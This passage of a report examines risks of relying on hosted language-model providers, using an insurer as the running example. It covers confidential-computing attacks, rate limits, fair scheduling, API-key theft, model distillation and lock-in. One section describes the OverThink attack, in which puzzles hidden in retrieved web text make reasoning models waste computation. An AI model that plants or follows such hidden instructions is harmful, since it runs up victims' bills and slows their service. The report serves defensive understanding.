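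This leak is also easier to repair than the physical ones. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to fix it in the software inside the protected area. Hornetz and colleagues built a table whose lookups follow the same pattern whatever the text, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. According to their website (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), they told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Apple's version on Google Cloud has a further defence because Apple also applies its inspection rules to the host's software, so a host altered to spy on its virtual machines should fail the check.

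In January, researchers from the CISPA institute in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw as low in severity, which seems too low because the flaw defeats the purpose of the protection. The company told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

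A team at ETH Zurich found three more ways for a malicious host to read and change protected memory. Two of them, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (XCA, 2026), exploit the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. At startup, a security processor inside the chip sets up a table that records who owns each piece of memory. *Mior* redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the setup seems to succeed, but the real table stays uninitialized and protects nothing. Both attacks can also forge attestation reports. The third, Staleus, gives the security processor an outdated view of memory, and XCA reports that it works on a fully attested virtual machine.

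Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets a host recover traces that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. Its discoverers and the Mior team both disclosed their attacks in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD planned to give server makers the complete firmware fix for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. The server makers then have to pass it on, so many machines are probably still vulnerable. An AMD report includes the firmware version, so a customer can get some protection by having its program reject old versions. That works only if the host hasn't already forged the report.

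An administrator who controls the host can therefore defeat the protection if the server's firmware is outdated, and probably needs physical access as well if it is up to date. The protection still prevents most of the ordinary accidents and abuses Apple listed in 2024, such as an engineer logging requests while troubleshooting.

### The NEAR AI intrusion of November 2026

NEAR AI sells access to open-weight models running in protected virtual machines. On November 8, 2026, an intruder got in without needing any of the hardware attacks, by using a flaw in SGLang, the company's serving engine, that let outsiders run code on the server.

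The intruder first gained control of one inference server and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI published an account the next day, listing what it had confirmed so far:

- The intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.
- They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired. For some, this included their plan and account balance.
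- They reached 18 customers' AI agents on an old system outside the protected environment, and took chat histories, settings and logs.
- Two customers' API keys were visible in logs.

NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It does not say how many requests passed through the server that day, or whether the intruder read any. The company cancelled all sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' keys, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It also reported the flaw to SGLang's developers and contacted the affected users.

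The company had promised that it could not read its customers' prompts, and nothing in its account suggests that this was untrue. The hardware kept out the operator and the host, as designed, but the intruder was already inside the serving engine. A serving engine has to decrypt prompts to process them, so anyone who can run code in it can read them.

Attestation could not have warned the customers. The processor computes the fingerprint when it loads the software, and it had loaded the approved version of SGLang, which contained the flaw. The intruder's code arrived later, while the engine was running, so it did not change the fingerprint. A customer who checked the report during the attack could have received a valid signature and a correct fingerprint. NEAR AI had published the code, so anyone could have looked for the flaw, but reading code doesn't guarantee finding its flaws.

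The insurer should therefore ask how much software runs inside the protected area and what an intruder could do there. Apple's design for Google Cloud is a useful model. Data from the network, which may be hostile, is first read by a separate process. The service restarts shared software after a short time so that an intruder cannot stay long. It keeps the keys used for attestation in another protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. These measures should limit how many people's prompts one flaw in the engine exposes, though they don't make the engine free of flaws. NEAR AI now says it will examine its serving software as rigorously as the protected environment around it.

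### Computing on encrypted data

Two mathematical methods can process a prompt without decrypting it on the provider's machines. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the customer can open. Multi-party computation splits every number into random-looking parts, such as 7 into 52 and −45, and gives them to different companies. Each company calculates with its own parts, exchanging messages with the others as needed, and the customer combines the results. The companies learn nothing unless enough of them secretly cooperate. With either method, an intruder who used a flaw like the one at NEAR AI to get into a single server would see only numbers that are meaningless on their own.

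Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are far too slow for ordinary use with large models. Homomorphic encryption turns each simple calculation into a great many, and multi-party computation requires constant traffic between the companies involved. Neither is well suited to the steps of a language model that go beyond adding and multiplying. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues used multi-party computation among three servers to run LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. It took around five minutes per token, so an answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours.

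In Wang and colleagues' test, a model of the same size on a confidential H100 generated about 25 tokens a second for each request, or about 7,500 in those five minutes. PUMA ran without GPUs, which explains part of the difference. But a system a hundred times faster than PUMA would still need three seconds per token, and the insurer's models are likely to be much larger than 7 billion parameters. For now, these methods suit small models and single calculations, such as a risk score, where a customer can wait for the result.

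## What rate limits protect and where they fail

Providers use rate limits to stop one customer from using up the machines that others need. They also expect these limits to keep total demand within what the hardware can handle, prevent runaway bills and slow down anyone who tries to copy the model. A single limit can't do all of this, because a customer's fair share of the machines changes from minute to minute with other customers' demand, while its budget doesn't depend on that demand. Someone copying a model may also pay every bill on time and never send requests unusually fast.

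Limits don't reserve any capacity for the customer either. Anthropic describes its own as maximum usage and not a guaranteed minimum.

### How a token bucket works

The tokens in a token bucket are units of allowance. They can stand for requests, model tokens or money. The bucket holds at most B units and refills at r units per second. When a request arrives, the limiter first works out how far the bucket has refilled:

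level = min(B, previous level + r × seconds since the last update)

If the request's cost is no more than the current level, the limiter subtracts the cost from the level and lets the request through. Otherwise it returns an error and can tell the customer to wait (cost − level) / r seconds.

In any period of t seconds, a customer can use at most B + rt, because the bucket holds at most B at the start and gains at most rt during the period.

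Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Start, limits Claude Fable 5.2 to 500,000 input tokens a minute. If the bucket holds one minute's allowance, B is 500,000 and r is about 8,333 a second. After a quiet night, the insurer sends 100 claims of 10,000 tokens each. The first 50 go through immediately and empty the bucket. The rest follow at one every 1.2 seconds, so the last goes through after a minute. In that minute the insurer has used a million tokens, twice the stated limit. Over an hour it could use at most 30.5 million, less than 2 percent above the limit.

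A provider that can't absorb such bursts can make the bucket smaller. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one per second, and it rejects requests when a customer's usage rises sharply. A simpler limiter, which resets a counter at the start of each minute, handles bursts worse because a customer can send a full minute's allowance just before the reset and another just after it.

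### Why providers count tokens as well as requests

Requests vary widely in cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A question of 100 tokens with a 50-token answer costs about a seventh of a cent. A request with 900,000 tokens of documents and a 30,000-token answer costs $4.20, which is 3,000 times as much.

The Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to this model. If each request contained 900,000 input tokens, the total would be 3.6 billion. A request limit low enough to prevent this would also block a shop's chatbot after a few short questions. Anthropic therefore sets a separate limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, enough for only two of these long requests. The request limit is still useful against floods of tiny requests, because the provider has to receive and check each one even if the model does little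 work.

Output is harder to limit than input because the provider can count a prompt when it arrives but can't know the answer's length until the model finishes it. One solution is to reserve enough tokens for the longest possible answer and return the unused ones afterwards. This keeps usage within the limit but wastes a lot of the allowance. With a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute and a maximum answer of 32,000, only 12 requests can start at once. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the customer has used only 6,000 of its 400,000 tokens.

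Anthropic instead counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the maximum that the customer's program asked for. The customer can therefore start hundreds of requests at once, which is much better when the answers are short. The risk is that all the answers turn out to be long, since the engine will have accepted the requests before the count reflects their length.

Anthropic estimates the number of input tokens when a request arrives and corrects it later. It does not count text read from the prefix cache, so a customer whose prompts are 80 percent cached can send 10 million input tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. This is reasonable for computation, but a long conversation takes up as much processor memory when it is read from the cache as when it is new, and a per-minute limit does not measure how long it stays in memory. Providers that want to protect memory also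 have to limit how much each customer runs at once.

### Sharing capacity without leaving processors idle

Fixed limits waste capacity. If the insurer runs its claims at three in the morning, it may hit its limit while the processors it could have used stand idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed deciding whose request to run next instead of turning requests away. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each customer:

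service = (input weight × input tokens) + (output weight × output tokens)

Output tokens normally get the higher weight because the model has to produce them one at a time. The scheduler works as follows:

1. When memory becomes free, it takes the earliest waiting request from the customer with the lowest counter.
2. It adds the cost of the input to that customer's counter immediately.
3. After each decode step, it adds the cost of every token the engine has just produced. It therefore never needs to know the length of an answer in advance.
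4. When a customer who had nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler raises that customer's counter to at least the lowest one among those already waiting.

Without the last step, a customer could stay away for a week, come back with a very low counter and monopolize the server until the counter caught up.

Sheng and colleagues prove that this is fair within a fixed margin. Call the longest permitted input L and the number of tokens that fit in the engine's memory M. If two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most

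2 × max(input weight × L, output weight × M)

Because the scheduler always picks the lowest counter, the counters of waiting customers never differ by more than the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. A customer's service during the period is the rise in its counter. In the worst case, one customer is ahead by the full gap at the start and behind by the full gap at the end, which gives the factor of two. The formula does not depend on the length of the period, so flooding the server all day gains an attacker no more than flooding it for a few minutes. The paper also shows that no scheduler that keeps the processor busy and never interrupts a running request can guarantee less than half this margin.

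Because output tokens count for more than input tokens, the margin is normally worth twice as many output tokens as the server has room for. The small server in the paper's first tests has room for 10,000 tokens, so the margin is 20,000. The server with eight H100s described at the start has room for about 1.5 million, so one customer could fall behind another by the equivalent of 3 million output tokens. The guarantee is therefore more useful over a day than over a minute.

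Typical differences should be much smaller, and operators can reduce them further. They can cap each customer's share of memory, although this may leave some memory unused. They can also predict the length of each answer, for instance from the customer's last five, count that length against the customer's share at the start and correct the count later. The scheduler added only about 100 lines of code to an existing engine. Each alternative that Sheng and colleagues tested, including request limits and first come, first served, failed on at least one kind of traffic.

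Later researchers have questioned whether tokens are the right measure. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single measure can be fair, because what is good for users often conflicts with efficient use of the hardware. It keeps one counter for user benefit and another for hardware efficiency, and combines them with predictions about incoming requests. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025) addresses a conflict between fairness and prefix caching, which arises because constantly switching between customers pushes their cached text out of memory. Its scheduler prioritizes requests that match the cache, as long as the customer hasn't used up its current share.

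All these schedulers divide the server's capacity between accounts, so one person with many accounts can get a larger share. An attacker who floods a server from 99 accounts while the insurer uses one can take 99 percent of the capacity, and the schedulers' counters will still show a fair division.

### Requests and agents that waste computation

Attackers can also overload a model with a few requests that each take a lot of computation. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) called such inputs *Sponge Examples* because they soak up energy and time. With a language model, asking for an extremely long answer is often enough. Token limits handle this fairly well when attackers use their own accounts, since they pay for every token and eventually reach the limit.

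Rate limits help less when an attacker can run up someone else's bill. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in text that a victim's program might retrieve from the web. The reasoning models they tested, which write out their working before they answer, worked on the puzzle before turning to the user's question. On one set of questions this slowed the model by up to 46 times, but the answers still fitted the question, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The insurer has the same weakness, because strangers write the documents that its claimants send in. Capping the length of each answer limits the damage but also cuts off some legitimate answers to hard questions.

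Agents can run up large bills without any attacker. An agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses the next action, and each step normally resends the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, then after n steps the agent has sent

2,000 × n × (n + 1) / 2 tokens

That comes to 2.55 million tokens after 50 steps, or about $10 at the input price of Opus 5.5. After 500 steps it is 250.5 million, or about $1,000. An agent that gets stuck and runs ten times as long as it should costs nearly a hundred times as much.

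Caching reduces the bill for the 500 steps to about $55 plus the charge for output, because Opus 5.5 charges only 20 cents per million cached tokens. It also makes the rate limit less likely to stop the loop, because only the one million new tokens out of 250.5 million count toward the input limit, and they might be spread over several hours. The customer has to stop such a loop in its own program, for example by setting a maximum number of steps or a budget for each task.

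### What a stolen key can cost

A thief who steals a key also gets the victim's limits, so the provider's published limits and prices determine the most the thief can spend. The next table assumes that the thief uses the full allowance for Opus 5.5 continuously, with no cached text, and that the victim has spent nothing else that month.

| Anthropic tier | Highest cost per minute | Per day without a cap | Monthly spend cap | Time to reach the cap |
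|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $16 | $23,040 | $500 | 31 minutes |
| Build | $40 | $57,600 | $1,000 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | $80 | $115,200 | $200,000 | 41 hours 40 minutes |

On the Scale tier, for instance, 10 million input tokens cost $40 at $4 per million, and 2 million output tokens cost another $40 at $20 per million. The thief can also use other models, because most have their own allowance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which would add as much as $92,160 a day.

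Someone who only wanted to hurt the victim could run up an even larger bill with cached text. The Scale tier's stated limits would let them send the same cached prompt of 900,000 tokens 13,000 times a minute, at a cost of $2,340 a minute, but Anthropic's limit on sudden increases in usage would probably hinder this.

Of these limits, only the monthly cap really protects the customer's money. Once a customer reaches it, requests fail until the first day of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. The error has the same type as an ordinary rate-limit error but doesn't include a waiting time, and a program that simply retries will keep failing. A small company whose key is stolen on the 2nd of the month might lose less than $500 and then go without service for four weeks. Until the cap is reached, the company and the thief also compete for the same allowance.

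Customers can limit the damage by giving each application its own workspace, a subdivision of the account, with lower spending and rate limits. Someone who steals the key to the insurer's chatbot then can't use up the insurer's allowance for claims. Anthropic does not allow a spending limit on the default workspace, so customers have to create others to get this protection. Organizations on the highest tier, Custom, have no monthly cap and arrange their limits with Anthropic.

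Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated in its first report that May that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. In a follow-up, Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests that attackers had sent to Amazon Bedrock. They sent hundreds on most days, but 61,000 within three hours on July 11. That is about 340 a minute, less than a tenth of what Anthropic's Start tier now allows for Opus 5.5, so a request limit of that size would not have stopped them. An alert that compared the account's traffic with its own history would have caught the jump.

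Losses have grown since then. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the highest total, up to $1 million for some enterprises.

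These figures fit the calculation above, although the cases involved several providers. At $115,200 a day, a thief would need almost nine days to spend $1 million. Victims who lost that much had either very high limits or nobody watching the bill. Companies call in Mandiant for serious incidents, so the typical loss is probably much smaller.

### Who buys stolen access

Thieves can sell access to the models instead of using it themselves. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. At Opus 5.5 prices, $60 buys 3 million output tokens, which a busy coding agent could use up quickly. David advises users to be suspicious of any offer far below the provider's own price. Buyers also risk their privacy, since the seller can read everything they send.

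Attackers don't need a stolen key when a server doesn't require authentication. In January 2026, Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* described a campaign that searched for such model servers and resold access to them through a marketplace called silver.inc. Per-customer rate limits don't work there because the servers don't identify customers. A different group was looking for MCP servers, which connect models to tools such as databases and file systems. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, this group's search made up 60 percent of the attack traffic by the end of January. The group may be after a company's data, which could be worth far more than access to its models.

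Resold access also helps people break into other systems. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency calls the sellers "illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Shutting down these resellers would help the companies whose keys they use, but it would probably do less to reduce the attacks, because many buyers could switch to an open-weight model.

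If a stolen key is resold, the victim faces not only the bill but also the risk that the provider will flag or suspend their account, because it sees attacks coming from there.

### Copying a model through its answers

People who copy a model through its API usually pay for what they use, so rate limits that protect budgets don't affect them. The number of answers they need depends on what they want to copy and how much each answer reveals.

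Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple models almost perfectly. One kind was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and receives p, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen requests are enough to solve for them. On Amazon's machine-learning service, the researchers copied a model that recognized handwritten digits with 650 requests in 70 seconds. Any rate limit strict enough to prevent that would also block honest customers, who routinely send 650 requests.

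Large language models have far too many parameters to solve for in this way, but their last layer is exposed. It multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each resulting list has tens of thousands of scores, but all the lists are combinations of only h basic patterns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected more than h of these lists and found h by counting how many were independent. They also recovered the matrix from the same data, apart from a choice of coordinates.

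They did this for two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that copying the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The other layers stayed secret, so nobody could have used this to run a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google responded by changing what their APIs reveal about the scores, which is a much better defence here than a lower rate limit.

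Hiding scores doesn't work against distillation, which trains another model on the answers. The provider can't hide the answers, because they are what it sells.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

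| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The DeepSeek accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. These responses are training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

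Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying data, and it used the accusations to argue for export controls that would hold back its competitors. Details such as the quick switch to a new model make systematic copying likely, but the number of exchanges does not show how much the three companies' models gained from them. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a normal technique that developers use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, treats the accusations as part of a long-running argument over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

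### Why many accounts defeat a limit on each

If one account can use at most B + rt units, then N accounts can use up to N × (B + rt). An attacker can offset a halved limit by doubling the number of accounts, while every honest customer loses half their allowance.

Anthropic's figures show how little the limits mattered. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts averages about 667 per account. The Start tier would let one account send that many requests to Opus 5.5 in ten seconds. Even if each account was active for only one day, it sent an average of about one request every two minutes. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but the campaigns could have stayed far below any limit that a normal business could work under.

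Attackers therefore care mostly about how much each new account costs. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists services that give away access without asking for a credit card. Cerebras, for example, allows about a million free tokens a day on most of its free models, so 1,000 accounts could collect about a billion. Mistral's free plan also needs no card but requires a verified phone number. Such checks make fake accounts more expensive. If a fake account costs $1 to create, 24,000 of them cost $24,000, but if each needs identity documents that cost $50 to forge or borrow, they cost $1.2 million. That would deter a petty thief, though perhaps not a company trying to save the far greater cost of developing a leading model.

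Anthropic says it has strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most. Its new customers may start with lower limits, which rise as they build a history. Both measures make fake accounts less useful, but they also delay real students and new companies. People who can't produce the right documents, or who live where the provider doesn't sell, lose access. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which is one reason resellers there have customers.

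Checks on single accounts can't reveal that hundreds of accounts belong together, so Anthropic looks for patterns across them, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. This is probably the most effective defence against copying, because a distiller has to send many similar prompts. Distillers have adapted, however. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of its ordinary customers. Closing these accounts would also cut off people who only wanted cheap access to Claude and may not have known how the reseller got it.

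Pattern detection also reduces customers' privacy, because it relies on the kind of stored records described earlier. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched details of others with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It could presumably identify any other customer's staff the same way. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so a mistake by one provider could affect a customer's standing with several.

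Providers will find it hard to avoid flagging honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. A company that legitimately sends thousands of similar prompts, as the insurer does with its claims, is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged. Providers can reduce the harm by slowing a suspicious account down and having a person review it before closing it. Customers can't control whether a provider does this, which is a good reason to have a second provider ready.

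## How customers become tied to a provider and how they can stay able to leave

A second provider only helps a customer that can move its work there. Lock-in means that leaving a provider is so difficult or expensive that a customer stays against its interest. This is a security problem, although people mostly discuss its effect on price, since a provider can charge more to customers who have nowhere else to go. If the insurer learns that its provider has sent customers each other's text, or has started keeping prompts it used to delete, the surest remedy is to stop sending claims. But if the insurer needs six months to move, it will probably keep sending them until the move is complete.

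### What ties a customer to a provider

The request format is the easiest tie to undo. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces both take a list of messages and return an answer, and gateways translate between them. Tool calls need more care because their formats differ. When a model calls a function in the insurer's program, for instance to look up a policy, it outputs the function's name and arguments. OpenAI's interfaces deliver the arguments as a string that the program must decode, while Anthropic's delivers them as structured data, and each expects the result back in a different form. A gateway can convert these formats, but it can't make two models behave alike. One model may look up the policy every time, while another does so only when the claim seems unclear.

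Customers who let the provider store their conversations have more to move if they leave. OpenAI's Responses API preserves a model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and a competitor's model can't use that reasoning. If the insurer switches to a competitor's model halfway through a claim, the new model gets at most the visible text.

Providers can also discontinue features that store customers' data. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, an older interface that kept conversations on its servers, to shut down on August 26, 2026, and told customers to move to Responses. In June, OpenAI announced that on November 30 it would also end its Agent Builder, reusable prompts stored on its servers, and its tool for testing prompts. Customers had six months to move any prompts and tests they kept only at OpenAI, but did not need to move those they kept in their own code.

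Prompts often need rewriting for a new model. Developers write them by trial and error, adding a sentence to stop the model inventing policy numbers or an example to fix the format, so a mature prompt consists largely of corrections for one model's weaknesses. Few teams record why they added each sentence.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the customer's own examples, ties the customer more tightly to the provider. With a closed model, the provider keeps the resulting weights. The blogger ypyl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Winds Down Fine-Tuning Platform by Early 2027* that OpenAI will switch off fine-tuning for all customers on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. After that, a customer will have only its training examples, if it kept them.

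Embeddings tie the insurer to its provider in a less obvious way. To search its files by meaning, the insurer has an embedding model turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and stores it. When an employee types a question, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest. A different model's vectors can't be compared with the stored ones, even if they have the same length, because each model represents meanings in its own way. If the provider retires the embedding model, the insurer keeps its vectors but can no longer compare new questions with them. Customers worried about this in 2026, when a *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum needed a correction saying that OpenAI was not retiring text-embedding-3-small, one of its embedding models.

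The other ties have little to do with the model:

- Safety filters differ. A new provider's filter may refuse medical details that the old one let through, just as Claude refused to help Hugging Face analyse its intrusion. Filter rules that the insurer set up in one provider's system need rebuilding in the next.
- Staff logins, permissions, alerts and private network connections belong to one provider's account system. A new provider also has to pass the insurer's legal review, and may take weeks to approve zero data retention.
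- Large customers often promise a certain amount of spending in return for a discount. If the insurer commits to $1.2 million over a year and leaves after six months, it may still owe half of that.

### What a move would cost the insurer

Suppose the insurer stores 2 million documents of 5,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. (The quantities in this example are invented.) At 10 cents per million tokens, embedding everything again costs $1,000. At a rate limit of 5 million tokens a minute, the job takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Splitting the text into passages of 500 tokens gives 20 million vectors. If each vector has 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes, the set takes up about 123 gigabytes, and the insurer has to keep both the old and the new set until the move is complete. Re-embedding is easy provided that the insurer still has the original text.

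Adapting the prompts is much more expensive. Say the insurer has 40 of them, with 250 test cases for each. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, it runs each of the 10,000 cases three times. Each run uses 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, so one round of tests costs $1,500 at Opus 5.5 prices. The insurer runs five rounds while it adapts the prompts. Claims specialists, who cost $80 an hour, spend six minutes on each answer that differs materially from the old model's. In the first round 1,500 answers differ, and in each later round 300 do.

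| Task | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding the documents again | 33 hours of machine time | $1,000 |
| Running the tests five times | 150,000 requests | $7,500 |
| Checking 2,700 changed answers | 270 staff hours | $21,600 |
| Rewriting 40 prompts, 12 hours each | 480 staff hours | $38,400 |
| Total | 750 staff hours | $68,500 |

Three people working 35 hours a week would need just over seven weeks. If the insurer had no test cases, writing them at ten minutes each would add 1,667 hours and about $133,000, and the move would take 23 weeks. Whether this insurer can leave within two months therefore depends mainly on whether it already owns a good set of tests.

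Even 250 cases per prompt are not many. If a model gets 95 percent of them right, chance alone can easily move its score by 2 or 3 points, so a slightly worse model might pass. The insurer should use more cases for the prompts where a mistake would do the most harm.

A customer that stays with its provider also has to do much of this work whenever the provider retires a model, although a successor from the same developer probably needs fewer changes.

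### How customers lost access in 2025 and 2026

Retirement is the most predictable way for a customer to lose access to a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is enough for the insurer only if it already has tests, and far too little otherwise. Retirement dates on cloud platforms can differ from Anthropic's own. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows six months between the notice and the shutdown of its older image models.

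The provider notifies its direct customer, who may not be the one who has to act. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for connecting business programs, that any automated workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Someone who had set up such a workflow a year earlier and forgotten about it would learn of the change when the workflow broke.

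Commercial disputes leave customers less time to switch. In June 2025, shortly after news that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), published for Windsurf, the company had less than a week's notice. Windsurf could not get enough capacity from other sellers of the same models. It removed free users' direct access to the models, let them use their own Anthropic keys, and offered everyone a cheaper rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

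The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the cut by saying that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing capacity was short. These are ordinary business reasons, which should worry any customer whose owner might change. By July 16, all Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that they could previously use only with their own Anthropic keys. Windsurf's problem was a shortage of capacity more than difficulty connecting another model, so a gateway would not have solved it.

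Governments can cut off access even faster. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

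The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Customers could do nothing to settle this dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can slow patching and push people toward less transparent workarounds, so suddenly losing access can create new security risks for customers.

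Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls on June 30. Fable's users had gone about 18 days without it. The harm was probably smaller than it could have been, because few customers could have built much on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do far more damage. A second seller of Fable 5 would probably not have helped, since the order applied to the models themselves.

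The Pentagon had also put pressure on Anthropic earlier that year. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. Such a listing could force a defence contractor to stop using a model that its provider was still willing to sell.

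| Event | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts Windsurf's capacity, June 2025 | Less than a week | Free users lose direct access to Claude |
| Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | A few hours at most | About 18 days without Fable 5 |
| Anthropic retires Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, June 15, 2026 | At least 60 days under its policy | Requests return errors |
| Cloudflare withdraws GLM-5.3 after its data leak, September 9, 2026 | None | 5 hours 40 minutes offline |
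| OpenAI ends Agent Builder and stored prompts, November 30, 2026 | 180 days | Customers have to rebuild or move them |

### Buyers who switch easily

Some economists would object that lock-in can't be very strong, because buyers switch AI models all the time. The best usage data for this view come from the marketplace OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses its records from 2024 to 2026 to measure how quickly a model loses value once better ones appear. Many OpenRouter customers use several models. Older versions also lose share within individual applications, so existing developers are switching models, and the pattern is not only due to new applications replacing old ones.

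OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. They are application developers who chose a marketplace because it lets them switch, and they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that companies with thoroughly tested systems will move more slowly. Changing versions also doesn't always mean changing providers, since an application that moves from one Claude model to the next still depends on Anthropic.

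A second set of records shows more inertia. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from the last quarter of 2025 that passed through AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures providers and routes requests among them. Customers kept using Qwen2.5-72B after its developer had released newer Qwen models, and DeepSeek's later versions did not fully replace V3 and R1. The likely reason is that keeping a version is safe once it has passed a company's tests, but the data can't distinguish this from satisfaction with the old model.

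The records suggest that lock-in depends heavily on how a customer builds its system. Developers who prepare to switch providers do switch, and the insurer could too if it were willing to pay for the preparation.

### Preparing to leave

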